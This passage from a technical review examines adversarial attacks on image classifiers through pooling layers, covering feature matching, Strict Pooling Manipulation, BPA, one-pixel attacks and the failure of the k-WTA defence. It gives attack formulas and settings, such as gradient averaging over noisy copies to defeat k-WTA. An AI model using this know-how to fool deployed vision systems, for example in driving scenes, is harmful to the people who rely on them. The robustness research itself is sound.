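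They then trained a network to keep its answer when its output shifts along the corresponding output directions. Each pass over the training data took about as much computation as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps, roughly a ninth of the computation for the usual 40. For changes of up to 1.2% of the image's length, the network was as robust as one trained with 40 steps. At 15%, its robust accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for the 40-step network. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the figures were 70.1% and 88.7%. The expansion describes the network only near the original image, so the seven directions no longer apply when the changes are large. The method provides no certificate, and Johnson and Rim tested it only on MNIST.

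## How do attacks aim at the pooling layer?

FGSM and PGD change an image to raise the loss at the network's output. This may change which activation a max-pooling window selects, but the attacks don't optimise for that. An attacker with full access to the network can instead choose target values for an internal layer and search for an image that produces them. Later layers receive only those values, so the values determine the network's output. If the target is a pooling layer, the attacker has to match the pooled values but not the larger feature maps they are computed from.

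### Copying another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, take a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$, usually from another class, and solve

$$\min_x\;\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_s\|_\infty<\delta,$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ is the list of values at layer $k$. In most runs $\delta$ was 10 of the 256 brightness levels. The formula contains no class labels. Even so, when they matched a late fully connected layer of Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, the network assigned the guide's class to 95% of 100 altered images. They also aimed at Caffenet's last pooling layer, which has 9,216 values, and the pattern of active units there came to look much more like the guide's than the source's.

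Running the attack on a linear approximation of the network around the source image in effect freezes every ReLU and every pooling winner in its original state. Images produced this way stayed at least 80% as far from the guide's features as the source had been. On the real network, with a large enough $\delta$, the attack cut the distance to half or less, even at the second convolution. The attack therefore seems to depend on ReLUs turning on and off, pooling winners changing, or both, but this test can't separate these explanations.

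*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) produces a transfer attack by driving one layer of a substitute model towards a target's features. *FDA* (Feature Disruptive Attack, 2019) corrupts the internal features instead of attacking the final scores.

### Strict Pooling Manipulation

Zhao and Li (2020) made pooling the main target in *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*. Their method, Strict Layer-Output Manipulation, forces any chosen layer to produce a prescribed output, and Strict Pooling Manipulation (SPM) applies it to pooling layers. SPM attacks come in two types. A type II attack is the familiar kind, in which a small change to the image changes the network's answer. A type I attack changes the image so much that a person would no longer see the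 same thing, while the network's answer stays the same.

Let $g(x)$ be the output of the chosen pooling layer, and let $h(x)$ be the verdict of an oracle, an imaginary judge that always classifies correctly. For an original image $\bar x$, the type I attack minimises

$$J_{\mathrm{I}}(x)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(g(x),\,g(\bar x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x),\,\hat y\big).$$

The mean squared error, MSE, is small when the pooled values match those of the original. The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the oracle puts the altered image in some other class $\hat y$. The weight $\lambda$ starts large, which pushes the image away from the original, and then shrinks until the pooled values match. The type II attack minimises

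$$J_{\mathrm{II}}(x)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(g(x),\,\hat P\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x),\,h(\bar x)\big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the pooled output of an image from a different class. Here the oracle term tries to keep the image looking like the original.

Neither formula limits how much a pixel can change, as $\delta$ does for Sabour and colleagues. The oracle is supposed to limit the change instead. Zhao and Li describe a stand-in for the oracle made of five separately trained classifiers, but they decided that the attacks worked without it and left it out of all their experiments. Only the first term of each formula remains, so both attacks adjust a starting image until its pooled values match those of an ordinary target image. The type I attack starts from noise, and the type II attack starts from an ordinary image of another class.

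A pooled target is easier to match than a full feature map. Suppose that in one pooling window the attacker's image gives the entries 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target image gives 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3.

| What has to match | Target value | Smallest L2 change to the window |
|---|---|---|
| All four entries | 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.762 |
| The maximum | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| The mean | 0.375 | 0.2 |

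Matching only the maximum saves the attacker more than half the effort, and in this window matching the mean saves even more. A type I attack can exploit the fact that, as long as one entry stays at 0.9, the other three can take any values between 0 and 0.9 without changing the maximum.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Zhao and Li support the attack with a counting argument. Suppose a convolution receives $c$ channels of size $a\times a$, so there are $ca^2$ numbers to choose. With padding at the edges, $k$ filters produce $ka^2$ numbers, and $n\times n$ pooling with a stride of $n$ reduces these to $ka^2/n^2$. Requiring each pooled number to have a given value is one equation. There are fewer equations than unknowns when

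$$k<c\,n^2 .$$

Without padding, an $m\times m$ filter fits in only $(a-m+1)^2$ positions, so the condition relaxes to $k<c\,n^2a^2/(a-m+1)^2$. With padding, the same count for the convolution alone gives $k<c$.

Popular networks usually keep or double the number of channels from one convolution to the next, so $k/c$ is 1 or 2. These ratios don't meet the condition for a convolution alone, but they do with 2×2 pooling, where the limit is 4. Zhao and Li infer that many images share one pooled output, while few or none share a convolution's output, and that pooling is therefore the weaker layer.

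The arithmetic is right, but it also applies to average pooling and to a convolution with a stride of $n$, which evaluates its $k$ filters at $a^2/n^2$ positions. Both leave as many numbers as max pooling does, so replacing every pooling layer with a strided convolution gives the same inequality. With max pooling, each equation also comes with inequalities that limit how far the attacker can go, because the other entries have to stay below the chosen maximum.

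Attackers can also change only the image's pixels, so they can't directly set the input channels of a layer deep in the network. VGG16 takes a 224×224 colour image, which is 150,528 numbers. Its five pooling layers compare with that in size as follows.

| VGG16 pooling layer | Numbers in its output | Relative to the image |
|---|---|---|
| First | 802,816 | 5.3 times as many |
| Second | 401,408 | 2.7 times as many |
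| Third | 200,704 | 1.3 times as many |
| Fourth | 100,352 | two thirds |
| Fifth | 25,088 | one sixth |

The convolution just before the first pooling layer has 64 filters on 64 channels, which easily satisfies $k<4c$. But all 64 channels are computed from the same three colour channels, and if the pixel values are taken as the unknowns, there are over five equations for each one. ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, has a single max pooling layer near its start, which outputs 200,704 numbers, again more than the image contains. The attacker is somewhat better off than these figures suggest, because a pooled value of zero after a ReLU only requires every entry in the window to be zero or negative before the ReLU, which is a set of inequalities and not an equation.

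Reconstruction experiments are consistent with this. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) tried to recover images from each layer of an early convolutional network and found that the first few layers are essentially an invertible code. Images recovered from all the convolutional layers, including those after pooling, were photographically faithful, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Their method favours natural-looking images, so it doesn't rule out that some patch of noise has the same code.

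### Would a network without pooling be safer?

A classifier that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores must give many images the same scores, whatever its layers are. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) directly tests this with an invertible network, which loses no information until the final step, which produces the class scores. The network still gives identical scores to images that look entirely different. Type I examples therefore don't require pooling in the middle of the network.

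A count of equations also can't explain why training makes a difference, because two networks of the same design have the same number of pixels and features however they are trained. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with adversarial training. They then altered one image to make its features match those of another, using the layer just before the classifier, which in a ResNet-50 is the output of global average pooling. On the ordinary network a small change was enough, and the altered image still looked like the original. On the adversarially trained network they couldn't get close to the target features with a small change. When they allowed any change at all, the result came to look like the target image.

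However, adversarial training may not remove type I errors. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that a model trained too hard to ignore small changes can also ignore changes that alter the correct answer.

The count doesn't matter for type II attacks, because the attacker needs a small change to have a large effect. Zhao and Li argue that convolutions amplify disturbances. They multiply a random disturbance by $m^2K$ for each $m\times m$ filter, where $K$ is the filter's largest absolute weight, and conclude that it grows exponentially with depth whenever $K>1/m^2$. This is too strong, because a filter with one large weight doesn't necessarily amplify. A 3×3 filter with 0.2 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has $m^2K=1.8$, but it shrinks every change to a fifth of its size. The formula is closer to a worst case, in which all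 the weights are as large as the largest one and all the pixel changes push the output in the same direction. The amplification also comes from the convolutions, so it isn't specific to pooling either.

### What the experiments found

Zhao and Li attacked a small MNIST network, VGG16 and ResNet18. For the two larger networks, they used photographs from ImageNet and driving scenes from KITTI. After 30,000 steps per image, they had produced noise that the networks confidently assigned to a chosen class, and slightly altered images that the networks confidently misclassified. For KITTI, they combined both types of attack on selected patches of a scene, and the network then failed to detect and recognise the objects correctly. These examples show that SPM can work, but not how often it succeeds.

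The comparison between layers uses only the MNIST network, which has two blocks, each with a 3×3 convolution, a ReLU and 2×2 max pooling, with four filters in the first block and eight in the second. Zhao and Li attacked each of the six layers in turn, with the same data sample and 800 steps each time. In the type I test they started from noise and aimed for the digit 0, and in the type II test they turned a 0 into a 3.

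| Target layer | Type I attack | Type II attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Worst: the noise turned back into something close to the original digit | Worst |
| ReLU | Barely adequate | Barely adequate |
| Max pooling | Best: the image stayed most different from the original | Best |

The second pooling layer was a better target than the first. Type I images differed more from the original and type II images differed less, although the search converged more slowly.

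We would expect this ranking from the order of the layers alone. An image that reproduces a convolution's output also reproduces the ReLU output computed from it, and the pooled output computed from that. Every solution for the convolution is therefore a solution for the pooling layer, which usually has others. Likewise, every solution for the first block is a solution for the second. By this logic, the ten class scores at the end should be the easiest target. Showing that pooling itself is the weak point would require repeating the attack with a different layer in its place, such as a strided convolution that shrinks the maps equally. Zhao and Li compared pooling only with the convolutions and ReLUs that precede it.

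The MNIST network is also a poor example of the counting argument. Its first convolution has four filters on one channel, so with padding $k$ equals $cn^2$ and the strict inequality fails. The first pooling layer then outputs 784 numbers, as many as a 28×28 digit has pixels. Without padding it outputs 676, and the condition holds. The second pooling layer outputs at most 392, which fits its better results. The slow convergence is another concern because the type I attack starts from noise, so an unfinished search will leave the image looking like noise. Zhao and Li also tracked the loss and the network's confidence, which partly guards against mistaking such an image for a successful attack.

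Sabour and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison for type II attacks, because they held the pixel budget fixed. Between Caffenet's second convolution and the normalisation layer that follows it, max pooling reduces the number of values from 186,624 to 43,264. With a budget of $\delta = 10$, the remaining distance to the guide was 66% of the original at both layers, and the two figures stayed within a percentage point of each other for every budget from 5 to 25. If pooling made the features much easier to imitate, the attack should have come closer to the guide after pooling. It did come closer at the third convolution, which has more values (64,896) than the normalisation layer. This is one pooling layer in one network, but it counts against the idea that fewer values automatically make an easier target.

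Sabour and colleagues also attacked networks with random weights. At the late fully connected layer, with $\delta$ at 10, the remaining distance was 12% for the trained network, 12% for a network with random orthogonal weights and 26% for one with ordinary random weights. They suggest that the architecture may be partly responsible for the vulnerability. Training can still prevent the attack, as it did for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

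Zhao and Li did not compare SPM with PGD or any other attack, so its relative performance is unknown. They argue that, without an oracle to constrain it, the search almost always reaches the desired class if it runs long enough, so success rates would be meaningless and image quality should be the measure. That is reasonable for type I attacks, but type II attacks already have a suitable measure, which is the number of successes within a fixed perturbation budget. Until someone tests SPM this way, there is no evidence that targeting a pooling layer works better than targeting the loss.

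### Searching for different winners

PCD, an attack from 2019, uses gradient ascent to produce different coverage of the pooling functions. The idea of coverage comes from software testing, where programmers measure the share of a program that their tests have run, because untested code may hide bugs. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. If a picture activates five out of eight neurons, the coverage is 0.625. Gradients then guide the search for inputs that activate the rest.

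A 2×2 max pooling window has four possible outcomes, one for each entry that could be the largest. If an image produces the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the layer selects the first entry. To make it select the second, an attack can change the pixels in the direction that increases $x_2-x_1$, which starts at −0.2, until the difference is positive. A layer with 64 feature maps of 28×28 has 12,544 such windows, far too many to try every combination of selected entries. Switching the selected entry also may not change the predicted class, because the pooled value doesn't jump at the switch, so the attack has to find switches that affect the later layers.

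Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2019), in *Generating adversarial examples for DNN using pooling layers*, report that PCD produced 672 adversarial examples from 2,707 images (25%), all with an L∞ distance below 0.3. PGD produced 449 (17%).

PGD's 17% success rate is surprisingly low. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is very large, and a single FGSM step of 0.25 fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network on most images. The low rate suggests that either the network had some defence or PGD ran with weak settings. If the settings were weak, PCD's lead could disappear after a few more PGD steps or restarts. PGD already changes many winners without targeting them, so it would help to know how many of the 672 images a strong PGD attack misses, because those are the cases where looking for new winners would add something.

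Research on neuron coverage gives some reason for doubt. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) state their finding in their title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided methods with PGD and another gradient attack on eight models and three datasets. The coverage-guided methods found adversarial examples, but these usually needed larger and more visible changes than those from the gradient attacks. Retraining on them protected a model against the same coverage-guided method but not against PGD, while adversarial training with PGD protected it against PGD but not against the coverage-guided methods. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated over 200,000 images in 2,095 test sets and found that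 raising neuron coverage tended to make the images less natural.

These studies measured neurons rather than pooling winners, so they relate to PCD only indirectly. The closest measure is top-$k$ neuron coverage, the share of neurons that have ever been among the $k$ most active in their layer. This resembles a count of winners, except that neurons are ranked across a whole layer instead of within a small window. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) found that, on CIFAR-10, this coverage was higher for ordinary test images than for adversarial examples, even though adversarial examples are the ones that expose errors.

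## Does max pooling hide useful gradients?

Max pooling passes a gradient only to the largest of the four entries in a 2×2 window. The other three get zero, which is correct for tiny changes. But attacks make larger changes, and a zero gradient doesn't show whether an entry is close to becoming the largest.

Suppose an attacker wants to lower the maximum of the window 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 to 0.6 and can change the entries directly. One FGSM step of 0.3 lowers only the 0.9, so the maximum is still 0.7. PGD with steps of 0.05 brings the 0.9 down to 0.7 in four steps, then lowers the two largest entries in turn and reaches 0.6 after eight. If the 0.7 had also received some gradient from the start, both entries would have fallen together, so FGSM would have reached 0.6 and PGD would have needed six steps instead of eight.

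Trained networks show a similar gap. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50, which has one max pooling layer, with an L∞ budget of 16 brightness levels. FGSM fooled it on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps of the same kind fooled it on 99.6%. The network's many ReLUs also block gradients, so pooling can't take all the blame for the weak one-step result. Still, the 99.6% means that max pooling hides almost nothing from an attacker who has the weights and takes several steps. (The gap between one-step and iterative attacks comes up again with max-pooled networks for point clouds.)

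In a transfer attack, however, where the same images were given to another network, Inception-v3, the one-step versions fooled it 32.8% of the time and the ten-step versions only 17.7%. The extra steps seem to fit the change too closely to ResNet-50, perhaps including the particular values its max pooling selects.

### The Backward Propagation Attack

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, argue that these blocked gradients make adversarial examples transfer badly. Their Backward Propagation Attack, BPA, leaves the forward pass of the substitute model unchanged, so max pooling still outputs the largest entry. In the backward pass, entry $i$ of a window receives the share

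$$p_i=\frac{e^{t x_i}}{\sum_j e^{t x_j}}$$

of the gradient. The shares add up to 1, as they do in ordinary max pooling, and an entry that belongs to several overlapping windows receives the sum of its shares. Wang, Tong and He call $t$ a temperature, but it works the opposite way from the $\tau$ of softmax pooling: $t=1/\tau$, so a larger $t$ gives a sharper choice.

| Backward pass | Share for 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
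|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max pooling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BPA, $t=10$ | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| BPA, $t=1$ | 0.362 | 0.296 | 0.180 | 0.163 |
| BPA, $t=0$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Athalye and colleagues used this replacement trick against layers with bad gradients. The shares are the derivative of $\frac1t\log\sum_i e^{t x_i}$, a smooth version of the maximum that rises whenever any entry rises. Softmax pooling has a different derivative, which for this window at $\tau=0.1$ gives the 0.7 a slightly negative gradient. The shares are therefore the better replacement for an attacker who wants to push the runner-up in the same direction as the winner.

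BPA also changes the backward pass of the ReLUs. An ordinary ReLU passes the whole gradient if its input $z$ is positive and none if it is negative. BPA instead multiplies the gradient by the derivative of SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. This derivative is $\sigma(z)\,(1+z(1-\sigma(z)))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A unit with an input of zero passes half the gradient, and one with an input of −1 passes about 7%.

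### How much of the gain comes from pooling?

Wang, Tong and He made adversarial examples from 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the target networks classified correctly. They ran PGD for ten steps with a budget of 8 brightness levels, using ResNet-50 as the substitute. Ordinary PGD examples fooled Inception-v3 16.34% of the time, and BPA raised this to 35.36%. Because BPA changes two kinds of layer, they also tested each change alone. The table gives the percentage of examples that fooled the target.

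| Backward pass changed for | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | Average of nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.3 | 36.9 | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| Max pooling | 20.3 | 44.7 | 7.7 | 21.7 |
| ReLU | 29.4 | 62.8 | 8.9 | 31.0 |
| Both | 35.4 | 70.7 | 12.4 | 37.1 |

The pooling change adds 4.1 percentage points on average when used alone and 6.1 when the ReLU change is already in place. Pooling therefore accounts for a fifth to a third of BPA's gain, and ReLU for most of the rest. That is a large share for a single layer, since the ReLU change covers the last eight blocks.

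Pooling matters more with MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that adds momentum by carrying part of each step's direction over to the next. The pooling change raises the average for this attack from 26.9% to 34.4%, and the ReLU change raises it to 40.1%. Against two of the three adversarially trained targets, the pooling change alone does better than the ReLU change alone.

VGG-19 would have been a better test of pooling, because it has five max pooling layers. With VGG-19 as the substitute, BPA raised PGD's success against Inception-v3 from 12.5% to 26.2%, but Wang, Tong and He don't separate the effects of BPA's ReLU and pooling changes on that network. LinBP, an older attack that replaces the ReLU derivative with 1 and leaves pooling unchanged, allows an indirect comparison. On ResNet-50, LinBP did nearly as well as BPA's ReLU change (27.2% and 29.4%). On VGG-19, LinBP reached 13.5%, about half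 of BPA's figure. Pooling might explain much of that difference, but LinBP also rescales the gradient in ResNet-50's residual blocks, which VGG-19 doesn't have.

### Why would a less exact gradient transfer better?

Wang, Tong and He's explanation is that the zeros throw away information about the loss. Their own experiments suggest that the number of zeros matters less than where they fall. When they deleted half of the gradient at random between two stages of ResNet-50, the average success rate fell only from 26.7% to 25.2%. Deleting 90% lowered it to 20.1%.

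They also replaced randomly chosen zeros in the max pooling derivative with ones. The average rose from 26.7% to 30.8% when they replaced 30% of the zeros, but fell to 26.0% when they replaced all of them, which gives every entry the full gradient. With PGD, replacing 30% did not change the average, while the softmax shares raised it by 4.1 points. Giving gradient to the runner-up therefore seems to help much more than giving it to entries regardless of their size.

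Their more direct evidence is a measure they call relevance,

$$\frac{J(x+\epsilon\nabla_xJ(x))-J(x)}{\epsilon},$$

which is how fast the loss $J$ rises along the computed gradient. Over 1,000 images it was 149.23 with the ordinary backward pass and 240.51 with BPA's. This is weaker support than it looks, because the formula doesn't adjust for the gradient's length. For very small steps, no direction raises the loss faster than the true gradient does, so a higher score there can only mean that BPA's gradient is longer. For larger steps BPA may have found a better direction, but the two scores alone can't show it.

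A simpler explanation is that the exact gradient depends on details that another network doesn't share. If two entries are nearly equal, which one is larger in ResNet-50 is nearly arbitrary, and the corresponding entries in Inception-v3 may have the opposite order. An attack that pushes both entries depends less on the details of the substitute network. This would also explain why ten exact steps transferred worse than one crude step, though these experiments didn't test it directly.

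### What newer benchmarks say about transfer attacks

BPA's advantage holds across several attacks but shrinks when the attack it is combined with is already strong. It beat the next-best method of its kind by 7.8 points with PGD, but only 2.3 with SSA, which alters the frequencies in the image before computing each gradient. All nine targets were convolutional networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) describes BPA and its relatives as designed mainly for such networks. Wang, Tong and He accept that BPA may not carry over directly to transformers, which lack max pooling and ReLUs.

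Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and found that some fail to beat established baselines under equal settings. They class attacks like BPA as "model-related" because they alter the forward or backward pass to suit the substitute's architecture. Their benchmark adds four vision transformers and five defences to the usual convolutional targets. Xiaosen Wang is lead author on both the review and the BPA paper, so the review isn't a fully independent check on BPA.

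The two papers also show that transfer rates from different experiments can't be compared directly. Both used ResNet-50 as the substitute, Inception-v3 as the target and a budget of 16 levels. Ordinary ten-step FGSM succeeded 17.7% of the time in the benchmark, while PGD, which is nearly the same attack, succeeded 36.4% of the time in the BPA paper. The experiments used different images and image sizes, and possibly different trained weights.

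Other recent evaluations criticise how attacks are usually tested. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) treats 16 levels as the common distortion limit and adds stricter tests, because large distortions can make attacks look more transferable than they are. BPA's main results use half that limit, which counts in their favour. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences and argues that earlier evaluations were not systematic. *TransferBench* finds that attacks using several substitutes at once tend to be tested under easy conditions, with too little attention to robust targets. BPA is weak against such targets, as its PGD examples fooled the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 only 12.4% of the time even with both changes.

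### Keeping only the winners as a defence

If selecting winners blocks some gradients by accident, a designer could try to block them on purpose. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in a network with a k-winners-take-all activation, or k-WTA. It keeps the $k$ largest values in a whole layer, across all its feature maps, and sets the rest to zero:

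$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$k$ is a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the number of values in the layer. With $\gamma=0.1$, a layer of 64 feature maps of 28×28 keeps 5,017 of its 50,176 values.

Unlike max pooling, k-WTA keeps each surviving value in its original position, so its output jumps when a different entry survives. Suppose $k=1$ and an attacker lowers one entry from 0.9 and raises another from 0.7 until they cross at 0.8. Max pooling outputs 0.8 on both sides of the crossing, but the k-WTA output changes from (0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8). If the next layer weights these positions by 2 and −1, its result drops from 1.6 to −0.8, and the gradient on either side of the crossing does not reflect this drop.

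Xiao, Zhong and Zheng prove that, with random weights, a smaller change to the input is enough to change the set of winners in a wider layer. In a wide network, almost any step an attacker takes will therefore cross some jumps. Training still works because a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few training images, so the total loss stays fairly smooth.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, they reported these results for a ResNet-18:

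| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, worst of their attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% |

On MNIST, k-WTA appeared to give 62.2% robust accuracy without adversarial training, compared with 0% for the ReLU network. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng expected the defence to survive the replacement trick because they knew of no smooth approximation to a k-WTA network, and they argued that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

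### How the defence failed

Tramèr and colleagues noticed several problems with the tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and without repetitions. Two of them, C&W and DeepFool, look for small L2 changes, so they should have done much worse than PGD under an L∞ budget, yet their results were often within a few points of it. The biggest omission was that no attack queried the defended network directly. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng had relied on transfer attacks for their black-box tests, which *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also criticises as weak and not adaptive.

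Running PGD for 400 steps didn't solve the problem. The loss jumped up and down during the attack, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the class scores along a random direction, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% of the input. The gradient was accurate only within each flat stretch, so it couldn't guide PGD past the next jump.

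They then averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Apart from a constant factor, each step used

$$g(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_xL\big(f(x+\delta_j),y\big),$$

with $M=20{,}000$ and Gaussian noise $\delta_j$ whose standard deviation equalled the whole attack budget. After 100 such steps, robust accuracy was 0% for the ordinary k-WTA network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. This takes two million gradient computations per image, which is expensive but needs no smooth approximation of k-WTA.

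So k-WTA ruined adversarial training, which had given the ReLU network 43.6% accuracy under the original attacks. If jumps in the loss make the attack used during training fail, the network learns from examples that are too easy.

Max pooling's output never jumps, so it is not a masking defence in the same sense. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng also tested a method closer to max pooling, local winner-take-all, which keeps the largest value of each small group in place and sets the others to zero. This is max pooling without the shrinking, but its output does jump. With ordinary training and $\gamma=0.1$, it reached 3.7% robust accuracy, but under the same short attacks, so even this small gain may not be real.

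### Checking a pooling layer for masking

A sensible first test of a new pooling layer is to run PGD for several hundred steps and plot the loss at each step. A loss that is still rising at the end means the attack needs more steps, and one that swings wildly suggests jumps like those in k-WTA. It also helps to restart the attack from different random points, since Tramèr and colleagues report that repetitions can often lower the measured robust accuracy by 10% or more.

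Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are a useful check because blocked or misleading gradients don't affect them. A score-based attack queries the network and estimates the slope from changes in its class scores. A decision-based attack sees only the final label, but Tramèr and colleagues say it can match gradient attacks if it runs until it converges. Transfer attacks are a poor substitute for either because even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

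The most specific test is to repeat PGD with a smoothed backward pass and compare it with ordinary PGD at the same number of steps. BPA's softmax shares take little compute and are easy to try at several values of $t$. Noise has a similar effect: if independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches each entry of the example window, the 0.7 is the largest entry in about 8% of the noisy copies, so it gets about 8% of the averaged gradient. If smoothing lowers robust accuracy noticeably, the layer was hiding useful gradients and the lower figure is the one to report. Wang, Tong and He measured transfer to other networks, not robust accuracy against an attacker who has the weights, so their results can't settle this for max pooling.

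## What can a few pixels, points or a patch do?

An attack on a few pixels or a patch leaves most pooling windows in the first layers unchanged, so it works only if a large change in the remaining windows affects the class scores.

### One pixel through many layers

Su and colleagues choose the pixel to change using differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidates by trial and error. Each candidate specifies a pixel's row, column and three colour values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it works better. The search uses the network's class probabilities but no gradients, so the zero gradients of max pooling can't affect it.

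On CIFAR-10, changing one pixel fooled VGG16, which has five max pooling layers, on 31.4% of the images. It also fooled a network with no pooling layers on 22.6%, so the attack doesn't depend on pooling. The nine-point difference is weak evidence about the effect of pooling, because the two networks differ in many other ways. On a second version of the dataset, with blurred and otherwise degraded images, the attack fooled VGG16 less often than the network without pooling (63.5% and 68.7%). Random changes to random pixels fooled VGG16 much less often than the other network (15.6% and 49.7%). Vulnerable pixels therefore seem to be rarer in the max-pooled network, but the attack's search finds one almost as often.

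A change to a single pixel can survive VGG16's five rounds of 2×2 pooling, which shrink a 32×32 map to a single number. Between the pooling layers are convolutions, whose 3×3 filters spread the change to neighbouring positions. Without them, max pooling would pass on one bright pixel unchanged, while average pooling would divide it by 1,024. The following table traces how far a change to a central pixel can spread in VGG16.

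| Stage | Size of the map | Positions the pixel can affect | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 32×32 | 1 | 0.1% |
| After two convolutions | 32×32 | 25 | 2.4% |
| After the first pooling layer | 16×16 | 9 | 3.5% |
| After two more convolutions | 16×16 | 49 | 19% |
| After the second pooling layer | 8×8 | 16 | 25% |
| After three more convolutions | 8×8 | 64 | 100% |

Pooling shrinks the feature map, so the next 3×3 filter spreads the change further. A strided convolution does the same, which may be why the network without pooling was also vulnerable.

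In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) measured how strongly a changed pixel affects the positions it can reach. They subtracted the feature maps of the attacked image from those of the original, layer by layer, in a residual network. In a typical successful attack, the difference started small and local, and by the last layer it was strong in more than a quarter of the map. But many failed attacks spread just as far, including one that lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the size of the difference did not separate the two groups. A one-pixel change can therefore easily reach the last layer, but to succeed it also has to push the scores in the direction the attacker needs.

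Vargas and Su also took successful attacks and applied the same change to a different pixel. The change worked on a random pixel 3.1% of the time for the residual network and 4.9% for LeNet, a small early convolutional network. It worked on a pixel next to the original 31.3% and 33.1% of the time, respectively. They conclude that the vulnerable area is a region rather than a single pixel. This fits how convolutions work, because moving the change by one pixel shifts its effect on the first feature maps by one position and otherwise leaves it the same. Still, about two thirds of the attacks moved to an adjacent pixel failed, so the exact position matters too.

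### A few more pixels

Much of the one-pixel research is hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covered 32 studies and found that the research relied too much on toy datasets and measured success inconsistently. Attacks limited to a fixed number of pixels, from 5 to 100, are now evaluated in a more standard way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports the following robust accuracies for its own attack, which can change each chosen pixel to any colour.

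| Network | Pixels changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine networks trained for L∞ or L2 robustness | 20 | 3.1–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained against few-pixel attacks | 20 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 20 | 17.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 50 | 3.3% |
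| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 100 | 0.9% |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of a 224×224 image. Training against L∞ or L2 attacks gives little protection against attacks that change so few pixels, but training against few-pixel attacks helps a good deal.

Gradients are a poor guide for attacks of this kind. Let $m$ be the true class's lead over the best other class, $g$ its gradient with respect to the $C$ colour values of one pixel, and $v$ the change to that pixel. The gradient predicts that the lead will change by $\langle g,v\rangle$, and the true change $\Delta m$ satisfies

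$$|\Delta m-\langle g,v\rangle|\le \tfrac12\lambda C,$$

where $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient itself can change. A tiny change would make the error tiny as well, but turning a black pixel white is not a tiny change. The gradients that max pooling and ReLUs block are one likely source of the error. On the nine networks trained for L∞ or L2 robustness, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28.

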